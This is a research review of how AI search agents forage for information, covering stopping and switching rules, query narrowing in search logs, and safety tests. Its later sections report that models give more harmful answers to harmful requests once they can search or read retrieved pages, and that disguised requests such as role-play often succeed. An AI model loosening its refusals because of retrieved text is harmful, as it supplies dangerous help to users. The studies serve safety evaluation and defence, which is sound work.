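The law schools were the exception because a single directory lists them all, which leaves little to gain from switching well between patches. Google's Gemini found 93.4% of the schools and Anthropic's Claude 91.9%, since an agent that finds the directory can copy nearly the whole list. PatchScout reached the same page but treated its roughly 200 links as ordinary candidates, competing with all the others it had collected.

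Most of the benefit came from switching at all. Moving on after every 50 pages, whatever they contained, gave 71% to 83% of the improvement that the best rule achieved over never switching. This fits the lighthouse example, where large errors in timing made little difference. The choice of rule still matters, because switching at random cut coverage of the law schools from 86.8% to 25.4%.

No switching rule was best on every theme. Rules that estimated the value of the unopened links gave the best coverage on three themes. On the autism programs, the agent compared each patch with the average of past patches. Many patches contained nothing relevant, so that average fell almost to zero and the agent had no reason to leave a useless patch. A fixed minimum worked better, although West and Dragut had picked its value for each theme after preliminary runs.

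One version, searching for universities, visited 2,457 pages in a single patch around the University of Chicago's website. It judged 2,399 of them relevant, but they came from only 28 web domains. The rule counted relevant pages as gain, so the patch scored very well. The whole run covered 2.4% of the universities.

### Foraging that nobody programmed

Agents can also learn to forage without being given a rule for it. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) put learning agents in a simple video game with two patches. Each step inside a patch earned points, starting at about 30 and shrinking by 1% per step. The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, and an agent could cross one square per step. Under Charnov's theorem, the best time to stay in a patch is about 24 steps for the shortest distance and about 40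 for the longest.

The agent DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and uses it to predict what will happen next, came close to the theorem's leaving times but, like most of the animals in Nonacs's survey, tended to stay too long. PPO, which learns by trial and error without such a model, was far off at every distance and stayed longest where it should have left soonest. A third agent never learned the task.

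Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, more than reward alone, produces good timing. The evidence is weak, because they compared one successful agent with two others and tuned none of them. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes agents that used memory to choose which patches to revisit, without an explicit model of their world. Both studies suggest that foraging can emerge from training, but their agents move around small game worlds and don't write queries.

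Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, looked for foraging inside language models. They asked five open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, to name as many animals as they could. People who do this tend to name animals in clusters, such as several sea animals and then several farm animals, and some psychologists treat each category as a patch in memory. The models' lists were clustered in the same way.

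The researchers estimated from a model's internal activity which words it was likely to produce. They counted how many of the top 25 were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. As that number fell, the model became more likely to switch to another category, as a forager would in a patch that is running out. They also found a pattern of activity that controls switching. Strengthening it in the model Gemma-2-9B raised the share of animals that began a new category from 29% to 70%, and weakening it cut the share to 7%.

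This is the best evidence that something like patch-leaving happens inside ordinary language models. But a model that lists animals doesn't have to interpret search results, and changing category takes no extra work. It may also be imitating the many lists in its training text that group related things together. Leckie and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to web search or to larger models.

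### Agents that answer too early

In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,608 questions about invented future events, such as football transfers in 2027. No model could have learned the answers in training, so every agent had to search. A language model stood in for the search engine. It supplied a needed fact only when a query asked for one detail about one thing, and answered broader queries with vague commentary.

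Eight models answered between 67% and 91% of the questions correctly when Chen and colleagues supplied all the facts for each question. When agents had to search without advice on how to write queries, the best, MindWatcher 32B, answered 38.6% correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 33.2%.

Searching became less productive as a run went on. In longer runs by GPT-5 and MindWatcher, the number of new facts per query dropped quickly over the first three queries, and MindWatcher found almost nothing new from the sixteenth onward. The agents also found needed facts less often. GPT-5 found one with about 32% of its first queries, but its running average soon settled at 22% to 24%. For MiniMax-M2.1, a Chinese open model, the running average fell from 23% on the first query to 13% by the 28th.

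Later queries may have missed partly because the easy facts had already been found, but the agents also failed to learn from their hits which kind of query worked. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B improved from 18.4% to 27.2% when the instructions explained how to ask for one detail at a time. It could write better queries but had not learned to do so from its results.

Many agents then answered long before they had enough evidence. Qwen3-32B made about 1.9 searches per question, whether the question depended on a few facts or on eleven or more. Each search could return at most one needed fact, so on the hardest questions the model typically had at most two of the facts when it answered. GPT-5 made almost ten searches on those questions but found only 8.4% of the facts.

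In this benchmark, accuracy rose steadily with the share of facts an agent had found, so continuing would often have been worthwhile despite the falling yield. MiniMax-M2.1 often did continue, and more than 250 of its runs reached 24 queries. Chen and colleagues offered only one search engine, so their experiment tests when agents stop but not when they switch sources.

### Agents that keep querying a useless source

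Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied what agents do when they should give up. Each question required two pieces of evidence, and the agent had up to eight actions to look for them in a collection of ten paragraphs. In some runs the search tool worked normally. In others it returned paragraphs from unrelated questions, either throughout the run, only for the first one to three results, or from the third result on. The agent could stop at any time and answer from memory.

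After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless, so the question never appeared in the agent's own run. The models whose judgments they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, and most of these models then queried the source again. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, reached this point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers made it answer at this point, it was right on 114.

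It can be sensible to continue after a useless result, since the source may recover. A good forager should still become readier to leave as the failures pile up. An agent that stops late may be responding to the failures or merely to the passage of time, so Zhang and colleagues compared decisions made at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far was useless) − P(answer | the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

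P is the probability that the agent stops and answers. Δ is positive if the agent gives up because the source keeps failing, zero if its decision depends only on how much time has passed, and negative if it tends to answer once it has found something useful. Without help, the four open models had Δ values from −0.11 to −0.02.

The researchers then changed the software around the models to force an answer after five useless results in a row. This is close to the giving-up rule that biologists have proposed for animals, except that it counts results instead of time. Δ rose, as it had to, reaching between 0.33 and 0.37 for the open models, and they also answered more questions correctly. The agents' own judgments therefore contained the information needed for a better stopping rule, but the agents had not used it.

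The original instructions left out the eight-action limit and the rule that a missing answer counted as wrong, which might explain some of the extra searching. With both included, the agents answered more often. But when the source was failing, the three smaller open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, still gave most of their answers at the last action. Doubling the limit moved their typical stopping point from the eighth action to the sixteenth. They made about twice as many calls to the failing source and got no more questions right. Qwen3-32B stopped only about one step later with the doubled limit, but it also made 46% more calls for no gain.

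Other kinds of information did little better. The smaller models still waited for the deadline when every call had a price, and they ignored a running count of their useless results. When the instructions included the stopping rule, only two of the four open models followed it, and only partly.

In the part of the experiment closest to real foraging, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a backup tool that searched an intact copy of the same collection, and described it as slower and more expensive. When the main source failed throughout, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched after the first useless result. By the fourth action, Qwen2.5-7B had switched on 49% of questions and Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%. The theory predicts that agents become more likely to switch as useless results accumulate, but none of the four noticeably did.

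Claude Sonnet 5, a newer and more capable model, was a partial exception. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the source had failed from the start than if it had failed later. Even so, it used its entire budget on 45% of the questions on which the forced rule had taken effect. Letting a model reason at length did not solve the problem either. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing source, up from 11%. But when the source would have recovered after two failures, it gave up before seeing a real result on 47% of questions.

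These sources failed suddenly, whereas a patch normally runs out gradually, and unrelated paragraphs are easy to recognize as useless. A repeat of the test used results that were on topic but contained no answer. The agents still answered on at most 23% of questions after five results that they had judged useless.

### How many searches are worth making

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured how searching affects models' answers. Half of their 1,188 questions had no answer, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Averaged over nine models from 2024 and 2025, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. It also reduced how often the models said that an unanswerable question had no answer, from 54.7% to 47.7%.

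For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, the researchers varied the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. The first search helped a great deal. Accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at a limit of about seven searches, while the cost of each correct response kept rising. Asking the model to reason harder nearly tripled that cost and raised accuracy on answerable questions by only half a point.

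When a question has no answer, an agent can still find many documents that look relevant (scent, in foraging terms) but none that contain an answer (food). Only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models retrieved for such questions suggested that there was no answer. When all the evidence suggested this, the models declined to answer at least about 90% of the time. The web mostly records what people know, so an agent that finds no answer can easily conclude that it hasn't searched well enough.

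When Xie and colleagues replaced an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia with a noisier collection of web pages, a correct response cost 3.6 times as much on average. They attribute the increase to extra searching, but their measure of cost also includes the text a model reads, so longer documents could account for some of it.

The best number of searches depends on the question and the model. In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) made a 14-billion-parameter model search a fixed number of times before answering. One search was nearly enough for simple questions. On questions that required several reasoning steps, accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell. A 7-billion-parameter model did best with two searches on the harder questions, while a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving up to the largest number tested.

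Sun and colleagues also trained agents to stop sooner. During training, the agent tried to answer after every search, and the reward penalized searches made after its first correct answer. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 1.27 searches per question and was slightly more accurate than a Search-R1 model of the same size, which averaged 2.36. Agents can therefore learn when to stop, at least on questions whose answers the trainers already know. In ordinary use, an agent has no known answer to check against and has to judge for itself when it has found enough.

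*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents built for long searches and found the same kind of waste. The agents often kept searching long after they had stopped finding new evidence. Agents that searched more were not more accurate, and the more accurate ones tended to be cheaper to run. This is a comparison between agents, so a given agent may still need more searches for a harder question.

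### How agents can make both mistakes

The agents in the parallel-world benchmark stopped too early, and those with a failing source searched for too long. Agents may stop when they have something to answer with and otherwise continue until they reach a limit, which would explain much of both results. If a question needs eleven facts, two or three may be enough for an agent to write a confident answer. An agent whose source returns nothing useful has nothing to write, so it tries another query.

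If we asked such an agent for the heights of twelve lighthouses, it might find three and guess the rest. If we asked for the name of a lighthouse keeper whom no source mentions, it might search until its budget ran out. The agent stops early in the first case, even though another query would be much more useful there than in the second.

The negative values of Δ support this explanation because they mean that the open models were more likely to stop after finding something useful than after a series of failures. People in Wilke's word-finding experiment did the opposite and stayed longer after a find. The agents' habit can make sense, since one find may be enough to answer a single question. It causes problems when the question needs more than the agent has found, or when the source contains nothing useful.

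The explanation doesn't fit all the results. On a failing source, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions, although it had found nothing, and searched to the end of its budget on 45%. No experiment has tested the explanation directly. If it is roughly right, the length of a run is a poor guide to how much an agent has found, because an agent that has made forty queries may be making progress or may be stuck.

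### What is left of the four predictions

These experiments did not test whether agents borrow words from promising results, as foraging theory predicts. The theory also predicts that agents leave a source because its yield has fallen, but this prediction mostly failed. The smaller language models did not become more likely to leave a useless source, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so only partly. The exceptions were DreamerV2 in its game, the models that listed animals, and systems with a built-in switching rule.

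DreamerV2 stayed longer when switching took more effort, as predicted, but nobody seems to have tested this on language models that search. The failing-source experiment put a price on every call, which raised the cost of staying as well as leaving. A proper test would give an agent two working sources and vary the number of queries needed to reach the second. This test would be cheap to run on harmless questions.

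Most of the models in these studies are small or date from 2025, and the one that responded best without help to a failing source was also among the newest. More capable agents may be better foragers, or they may just write better queries, which would shorten their searches without making them more responsive to falling yields.

The experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether a search moves toward specifics when specifics count as gain. PatchScout's long stay at the University of Chicago shows how closely an agent with a built-in rule follows its definition of gain. In the parallel-world benchmark, only specific queries produced gain, yet the agents did not get better at writing successful ones during a run. This counts somewhat against the idea that searches automatically become more precise as they go on. But a very specific query can still miss, so a falling hit rate doesn't show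 whether the queries were becoming broader or narrower.

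## Search logs and whether queries grow more specific

Search logs keep the wording and order of every query, so they can show whether agents' queries become narrower as a search goes on. In the largest log of agent searches, narrowing is more than twice as common as broadening, but most steps are neither. The log has no information about how dangerous the queries are, so it can be used to test whether they become more specific but not whether they become more hazardous, and escalation requires both.

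### How Ning and colleagues labelled the log

Ning and colleagues studied 14.44 million requests sent to DeepResearchGym, a free search service for research agents, between June and December 2025. The service searches two fixed collections of web pages. For each request it records the query, the time, the client's IP address and the number of pages requested. It doesn't record which model wrote the query, what the user wanted or whether the agent found it.

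Ning and colleagues first grouped the requests into the 3.97 million sessions. They used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to label whether pairs of queries from the same address served the same research task, then trained a classifier on about 200,000 of these labels. The classifier compared each new query with the latest query in every open session from that address. It added the query to the best match, or started a new session if nothing matched well enough or more than ten minutes had passed.

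GPT-5 nano then labelled every step from one query to the next in a sample of about 113,000 sessions, each with two to ten queries. The table breaks down the roughly 339,000 steps by label.

| Move | What the new query does | Share of steps | Average change in words | Overlap in results | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialization | Adds constraints | 21.8% | +1.5 | 23% | 7 s |
| Generalization | Removes constraints | 9.0% | −2.4 | 23% | 8 s |
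| Exploration | Turns to another facet of the topic | 37.1% | 0.0 | 7% | 14 s |
| Repetition | Asks the same thing again | 32.2% | −0.1 | 78% | 6 s |

A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, assigned the same label to 95% of 2,000 steps. The labels are therefore consistent, although both models could have made the same mistakes.

It's less clear who made these searches. The requests came from only 558 addresses, about 26,000 each, so much of the traffic may come from researchers running experiments. Ning and colleagues checked a million queries against four well-known benchmarks and found that fewer than 0.4% resembled a benchmark question. But they did not check against Researchy Questions, the set that *DeepResearchGym* (2025), the paper that introduced the service, uses for its own evaluation.

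### One session under two sets of labels

Suppose an agent is helping someone plan a trip to see puffins on a Scottish island. The table labels its queries in two ways. The last column uses the rules from *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), which compare the text of queries rather than their meaning.

| Query | Label by meaning | Label by text |
|---|---|---|
| puffins Isle of May | (start) | (start) |
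| puffins Isle of May June | Specialization | Words added |
| puffin chicks hatching Isle of May early June | Specialization | Other change |
| puffins Isle of May | Generalization | Duplicate of an older query |
| Isle of May ferry | Exploration | Other change |
| boat to Isle of May | Repetition | Other change |

When the queries are classified by meaning, the agent narrows its search twice, broadens it, turns to transport and then repeats itself. Classifying them by text captures only the first narrowing, when the agent adds words at the start. The second is classified as "other change" because "puffins" became "puffin", and the repeated ferry query no longer counts as a repeat because it was reworded.

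The session also shows that counting moves doesn't measure how specific a search has become. Two moves narrow the query and one broadens it, but the last query is no more detailed than the first.

### How strong the drill-down bias is

Ning and colleagues describe a "drill-down" bias, in which agents tend to add constraints or move to a nearby facet and seldom step back to reconsider. Broadening was the rarest move overall, and agents narrowed their query immediately after nearly half of their broadening steps.

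The bias toward narrowing is real, but it has little effect on a typical session. The labelled sessions average about four queries, or three steps. At the measured rates, that gives two narrowing steps for every three sessions and one broadening step for every four sessions. A broadening step also removes more words than a narrowing step adds. If we weight the changes in length by how common each move is, queries grew by about 0.09 words per step, or less than one word over ten queries. Length is a crude measure of detail, since a date can be more precise than a long sentence. But if agents were steadily adding constraints, their queries should have grown more than that.

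In how-to sessions, 28.0% of steps were specializations, compared with 21.1% in fact-seeking sessions and 26.4% in analytical ones. This could matter for safety because operational instructions are a kind of how-to knowledge. But part of the gap arises because agents looking for facts repeat themselves more often. Without repetitions, the share is 36% in how-to sessions and 32% in each of the other two types. How-to sessions also make up only 4% of the sample, and their queries are about things like homemade shelves and driving tips.

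Ning and colleagues report that narrowing becomes more common as how-to sessions go on, while repetition becomes more common in fact-seeking sessions, reaching 43% of steps by the ninth step. Only long sessions have a ninth step, so some of these trends may reflect differences between long and short sessions rather than a change within any one session.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) makes a stronger claim about narrowing. Amani, Lee and colleagues analyzed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that queries became more specific about dates, places and names with each round of searching. These are ordinary users of commercial products, so the result usefully complements the DeepResearchGym log. But the scoring described in the paper gives a rewritten query 1 if it is more specific than the previous one and 0 otherwise.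 The score shows that narrowing is common but doesn't measure how much of it lasts, since an agent that alternated between a detailed query and a vague one would score 50%.

Agents also tend to return to the same material. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, analyzed 26,482 runs by Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba. The first ten results were all new at the first search, but on average only 7.6 were new at the second, 6.6 at the third and 3.9 from the eighth on. Foraging theory predicts this falling yield from a patch, and the agent responded to it with queries that closely resembled its earlier ones.

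### How the request affects narrowing

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found that all three agents they tested narrowed less and changed facet more often when given the vaguest versions of research questions, even though a vague question leaves more to narrow down. They took the questions from three benchmarks and removed details such as time periods, places and technical terms. The agents answered both the full and the stripped-down versions, and a language model labelled their steps with Ning's four moves.

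This is the best evidence here on what causes narrowing, because the researchers changed the request and kept the agents the same. Agents may look for detail when the goal calls for it, or a detailed request may just give them constraints to add one at a time. Either way, the tendency to narrow isn't simply a fixed trait of an agent. A user who already knows the technical terms will probably get a narrower search than one who doesn't.

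### Where the new words come from

Ning and colleagues measured borrowing by comparing each query with the pages the agent had already retrieved. The service doesn't store its results, so they sent the old queries again and collected the pages. If N is the set of words in a query that were not in the previous one, and E is the set of all words in the pages retrieved so far, then

borrowed share = |N ∩ E| / |N|

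In the puffin example, the third query adds "puffin", "chicks", "hatching" and "early". If the earlier pages contained the first three but not "early", the borrowed share is 75%.

Overlap averaged 78% on specialization steps, 70% on exploration, 53% on generalization and 21% on repetition. Steps with no new words count as zero, which partly explains the low figure for repetition and also lowers the overall average of 54%. Most of the overlap was with the latest results. Counting only those, the average for specialization was 71%.

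This pattern is consistent with agents following scent, but it could also arise without agents borrowing words from the pages they retrieve. Several web pages on a topic contain a large share of the words anyone would use to ask about it, so the new query words would overlap heavily with those pages even if the model relied entirely on its memory. Ning and colleagues do not report how often the new words appear in similar pages that the agent never retrieved, which would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

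The log doesn't include users' requests, so a word the user typed counts as borrowed from the search results if it also appears there. Amani and colleagues could see the conversations, and on ChatGPT and Claude they traced most new words in later queries to the conversation and very few to search results. Results contributed much only on Grok. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents with vague requests used more words that did not appear in the request, the earlier queries or the retrieved pages. Those words presumably came from the model's memory. None of the three agents borrowed more from results to make up for the missing detail, and two borrowed less.

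More than half of the gaps between queries in the DeepResearchGym log are ten seconds or shorter, and some agents send several queries at once. If an agent sends two queries together, the later one in the log can't be a reaction to the earlier one's results, even if it shares words with those results.

Foraging theory predicts that agents borrow more from results that look useful than from other recent results. The log can't be used to test this because it doesn't record what an agent read or was looking for.

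### Why smaller agents seemed to stop narrowing

Pezzuti and colleagues recorded complete runs, so they did not have to reconstruct sessions. They gave about 205,000 benchmark questions to small agents with 3 or 7 billion parameters and published the runs as the Agentic Search Queryset. The agents added or removed words only in the first few steps. From the third step on, agents also issued the same query twice in a row, and they tended to alternate between rewriting a query and going back to an old one. Changing the quality of the search engine barely changed this pattern.

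This seems to differ from Ning's finding that agents keep narrowing their queries, and do so more over time in how-to sessions. Much of the difference probably comes from how Ning and Pezzuti define narrowing. As the puffin session shows, comparing text catches narrowing only when the agent keeps the old query intact and adds to it. An agent is most likely to do that early on, while still polishing the user's question. Later narrowing usually involves rewording, which counts as "other change" under Pezzuti's rules.

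The agents also differ. Pezzuti's were small models trained mainly on factual questions, and the least active made fewer than 300 searches for one set of 7,405 questions. Runs that reached a late step were therefore unusual, and some were stuck in loops, the longest lasting 186 steps. Ning's sample excludes such loops because it leaves out sessions with more than ten queries. It may also contain larger models, but nobody can tell from the log.

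In both studies, agents often returned late in a search to areas they had already searched. Both datasets are public, so researchers could apply both sets of labels to the same runs and see how much of the disagreement remains.

### From specific to dangerous

A search that narrows steadily doesn't necessarily become more dangerous. An agent researching a disease can narrow from its history to the guest list of a single 1920s conference without seeking any harmful information. A search can also become more dangerous without narrowing, as when an agent turns from a harmless facet of a subject to a hazardous one. Ning's labels record a turn to another facet as an exploration step, whether the new facet is harmless or not.

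In medical searches, a more specific query does not always reflect a more serious concern. In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz studied people who look up a common symptom and end up reading about a rare and serious illness. They defined escalation as a rise in the severity of the concern, not in the specificity of the query. Someone who goes from "headache" to "caffeine withdrawal headache" has narrowed the search and probably feels better, while someone who goes from "headache" to "brain tumor" has escalated with hardly any added detail. Counting specialization steps would flag the first person instead of the second.

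Narrowing is also too common to be much of a warning sign, since competent research on almost any subject would trigger an alarm based on it. If each step independently has a 21.8% chance of being a specialization, about half of all four-query sessions contain at least one, as do about 89% of ten-query sessions.

These results don't rule out escalation in dangerous searches. The log has no labels for harm, and many of its sessions contain only one query, so they can't escalate. A few hazardous searches could clearly escalate without visibly changing any of the averages.

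### What a log study of escalation would need

White and Horvitz's work is a useful model because they measured severity separately. They made lists of 12 common symptoms, the usual harmless explanations for them and the serious illnesses linked to them. One of the pair, who had medical training, checked the explanations. They then looked for searchers who moved between the lists within a single session. They also surveyed 515 people, about a fifth of whom said that searches on basic symptoms often or always led them to read about serious illnesses. The logs could not show whether searchers had become anxious or were just curious.

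*Predicting Escalations of Medical Queries Based on Web Page Structure and Content* (White and Horvitz, 2010), a follow-up study, examined the page a person had read just before the next query. In a sample with equal numbers of escalations and non-escalations, 68.6% of the next queries were escalations when the page mentioned a serious illness before a harmless explanation, compared with 33.4% when the harmless explanation came first. Worried people may choose more alarming pages, so the order may not have caused the difference. White and Horvitz also distinguished sessions that moved to a harmless explanation, moved to something unclassified or ended. A study of agents would need the same distinctions, because a run that ends after two queries may have succeeded, failed or met a refusal.

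For agents, researchers would have to score every query separately for specificity and danger. The judges should see the queries in random order, because reading a run from start to finish may lead them to see escalation that isn't there. A run would count as escalating if its later queries scored higher on both scales than would be expected if the queries were in random order. Researchers would also need harmless runs of similar length on related subjects to learn how much of the rise is normal.

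The user's request matters as much as the queries, because a developer needs a different remedy when the agent drifts toward dangerous details on its own than when the user asks for them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the request, the results the agent saw before each query, and the final answer. They also need to link sessions from the same account, because a ten-minute cutoff splits a slow search into several short sessions.

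AI companies already hold most of these records for their own products, and they could publish the scores without the queries. Outside researchers could add danger scores to Ning's public log, but they would still have to guess what each user wanted.

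## Safety tests of agents that can search

Safety tests provide labels for harm, which search logs lack. In a typical test, researchers give an agent a harmful request and have a second model judge the answer. Most models gave more harmful answers when they could search, and much of the increase came with the first page they read. But nearly all the requests were harmful from the start, so these tests provide little evidence about whether a harmless search can turn dangerous.

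### How much harm search adds

In the SafeSearch study, Zhan and colleagues tested each model in three setups: alone, with passages retrieved using the user's exact words as the query, and as an agent that decided whether to search. They also trained agents built on two of the models to answer factual questions, with no reward for safety. The table shows what share of the answers to the 313 plainly worded harmful instructions were harmful.

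| Model | No search | Always retrieves | Agent | Agent trained for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% | not trained |
| Mistral-NeMo, 8 billion | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% | not trained |

Zhan and colleagues summarize their results as showing that agents are up to twice as harmful as the model alone, and up to three times as harmful after training for usefulness, though the largest increase they measured after training was about 2.5 times. The untrained Mistral agent was nearly six times as harmful as the model alone, but only because that model was so safe without search. On 500 requests disguised with tricks such as role-play, the models gave harmful answers 56% to 87% of the time without search, and adding search made little difference.

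Search barely affected the 14-billion-parameter agent, but the same model became twice as harmful when it always received passages. It may have been better at deciding when not to search than at handling what it read. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) removed that decision by telling models which page to fetch. In their tests, the same 14-billion-parameter model worsened about as much as the two smaller ones, and a 32-billion-parameter version worsened about half as much.

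Nawal and colleagues paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages. Across eight open models, the share of answers scoring at least 3 on a five-point harm scale rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one. This confirms the basic finding with different requests and with real web pages instead of Wikipedia.

Training an agent to be useful does not always make it give more harmful answers. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter agent with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, using the same reward for correct answers. Averaged over their three sets of requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 47% to 52% with PPO but fell to 41% with GRPO.

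### The effect of the first page

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared five models with and without search. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 97% of the time on average without search and 80% with Wikipedia. With two kinds of web agent, they refused 78% and 83%, so the open web was not clearly worse than Wikipedia. Telling the models to consider safety before searching and to check the answer afterwards recovered only part of the loss.

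On both sets of harmful requests, every agent refused more often than the "uncensored" copy of its model, which was altered to stop refusing. Yu and colleagues' claim that agents with search often behave more unsafely than uncensored models therefore does not hold for refusals.

Their most useful experiment on the effect of making many queries varied how much one small model could retrieve. In one version, it made a single query and read one document. In another, it searched in four rounds and retrieved ten documents each time. Most of the loss of safety appeared with the single document, and the extra rounds added little. The researchers then improved the agent's queries. In a separate test, this raised the share of needed documents it found from 17% to 50%. Safety did not get worse and was slightly better on several measures.

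Longer and more successful searches were not more dangerous, as they should have been if harm built up while an agent foraged. The change looks like a single step near the start of a run. This is evidence against gradual escalation on these requests, but four rounds is a short search, and Yu and colleagues scored only the final answers.

### Why retrieved pages have this effect

Zhan and colleagues propose that an agent can start with a harmless framing and drift from it because of the text it retrieves. Suppose a user asks how to track someone without consent. The agent might look up court cases to explain the law. Some of the cases describe what the offenders did, and the agent repeats those descriptions to the user to stay consistent with its sources.

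This account is plausible, but Zhan and colleagues did not test it, which would require comparing what the agent intended at each step with what it did next. They found that answers were most often harmful in runs with an unsafe query and least often in runs with no search, except on the disguised requests. Across agents, the correlation between unsafe searching and harmful answers was 0.75. But a worse request tends to produce both a worse query and a worse answer, so the correlation doesn't show that the query made the answer harmful. In the test described earlier, blocking unsafe queries reduced harmful answers by only about five percentage points.

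Nawal's results suggest a different explanation, in which a relevant page introduces a subject and the model supplies the harmful details itself. Even pages that argued against the harmful behavior raised the average harm score of the open models from 1.80 to 2.25, on a scale from 1 to 5. Harmful details in these answers were often missing from the page, so they must have come from the model's memory. Pages on unrelated subjects had almost no effect, with an average score of 1.72.

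Fetching a page in response to a harmful request also seems to make the answer somewhat more harmful than having the page already. Models' answers had an average harmfulness score of 2.66 when they fetched the page after receiving the request, and 2.44 when they had fetched the same page before. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse once it has fetched a page for a harmful request. Yu and colleagues similarly suspect that search instructions shift the model's attention from judging a request to completing it.

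If harmful details come from the pages an agent reads, it can collect more of them as it searches, and its path through the web matters a great deal. If they come from the model's memory, one page may be enough, and the gain curve is a poor measure of danger. Nawal's requests range from copyright violations to dangerous substances, and much of what many of them ask for is already in models' memory. Memory is less likely to contain the obscure facts that Lewis and colleagues consider most hazardous, so an agent would have to search for those.

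More heavily safety-trained models were less affected. Pages that opposed the request raised harm scores by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.4 and 0.6 points for two Gemini models. Most of these closed models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models.

### Rewarding safe queries

Zhan and colleagues trained their agents on about 79,000 factual questions and 12,000 disguised harmful requests. For a harmful request, an unsafe final answer scored −1.5 and a safe one scored 1 to 4, depending on how helpful it was. An agent could therefore earn more by offering a safe alternative than by simply refusing. The reward also included a small term for each query:

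query reward = 0.01 × 0.9^(t−1) × v

Here t is the query's position in the run, and v is 1 for a safe query and −3.5 for an unsafe one. Three unsafe queries lowered the score by less than 0.1 points in total, so the score still depended mostly on the final answer.

With PPO, the 7-billion-parameter agent's average rate of harmful answers was 1.4% after this training, compared with 52% after training for usefulness alone. The agent answered factual questions about as well as before. The reduction was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter agent, from 68% to 26%.

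The reduction of more than 90% is for the full method. Without the query reward, the larger agent's average was 6.1%, already an 88% reduction. An agent trained with neither the query reward nor the helpfulness score was as safe as one trained with the full method, at 1.2%, but its answers were much less helpful and it rarely searched. The query reward therefore helped agents search safely instead of avoiding search.

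Even so, much of the improvement coincided with less searching. The agent trained for usefulness searched on 63% to 73% of the harmful requests, depending on the set, while the SafeSearch agent searched on 5% to 22%.

*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeSearch with its own training method and found a smaller benefit from SafeSearch. SafeSearch reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 58% to 20% on the same 7-billion-parameter model, and from 44% to 25% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama agent's rate was 27% before any training. The study's judge rated even the plain 7-billion-parameter model as more harmful than Zhan's judge had, so the percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, the 90% reduction may not hold for other models.

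Shen and colleagues also report that SafeSearch agents took about three steps per request, compared with about five for agents without safety training. Agents stop early when they refuse, so short runs can be a result of safe behavior rather than its cause. Limiting the other agents to three steps would therefore not necessarily make them equally safe.

The factor of 0.9 in the query reward makes each query count less than the one before. Over three queries this hardly matters, but if developers kept the formula for long runs, the twentieth query would count only 14% as much as the first. If searches escalate, the later queries most need a penalty.

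### Guards at each stage of research

Besides training the model, developers can put checks around it. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) placed guards at four stages of a deep-research system to check the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the final report.

The guards on the request, plan and report rate problems from 1 to 3. At 3, the system refuses to continue, though if the problem is in a plan, it may request a new one. At 1 or 2, it rewrites the material and continues. The guard on sources marks malicious pages and scores each source for helpfulness, authority and timeliness. If a guard's confidence in its judgment is too low, it refers the case to a person.

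One rule in this system is close to a test for escalation. If severity has risen at least once and never fallen over recent stages, the guards become stricter and consult a person more readily. Ratings of 1, 1 and 2 would trigger the rule, but 2, 1 and 2 would not.

Huang and colleagues tested the system on 828 requests with five models, including GPT-5. The guards improved the rate of successful defense by 16.53% and reduced unnecessary refusals to 6%. Some of the requests were malformed or too large rather than dangerous, so the defense rate doesn't measure protection against harm alone.

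The escalation rule compares stages, not queries, and an agent may make dozens of queries within the research stage. The guard at that stage checks each source separately. If pages that look harmless individually are dangerous in combination, the guard that checks the report is the first that could detect the danger.

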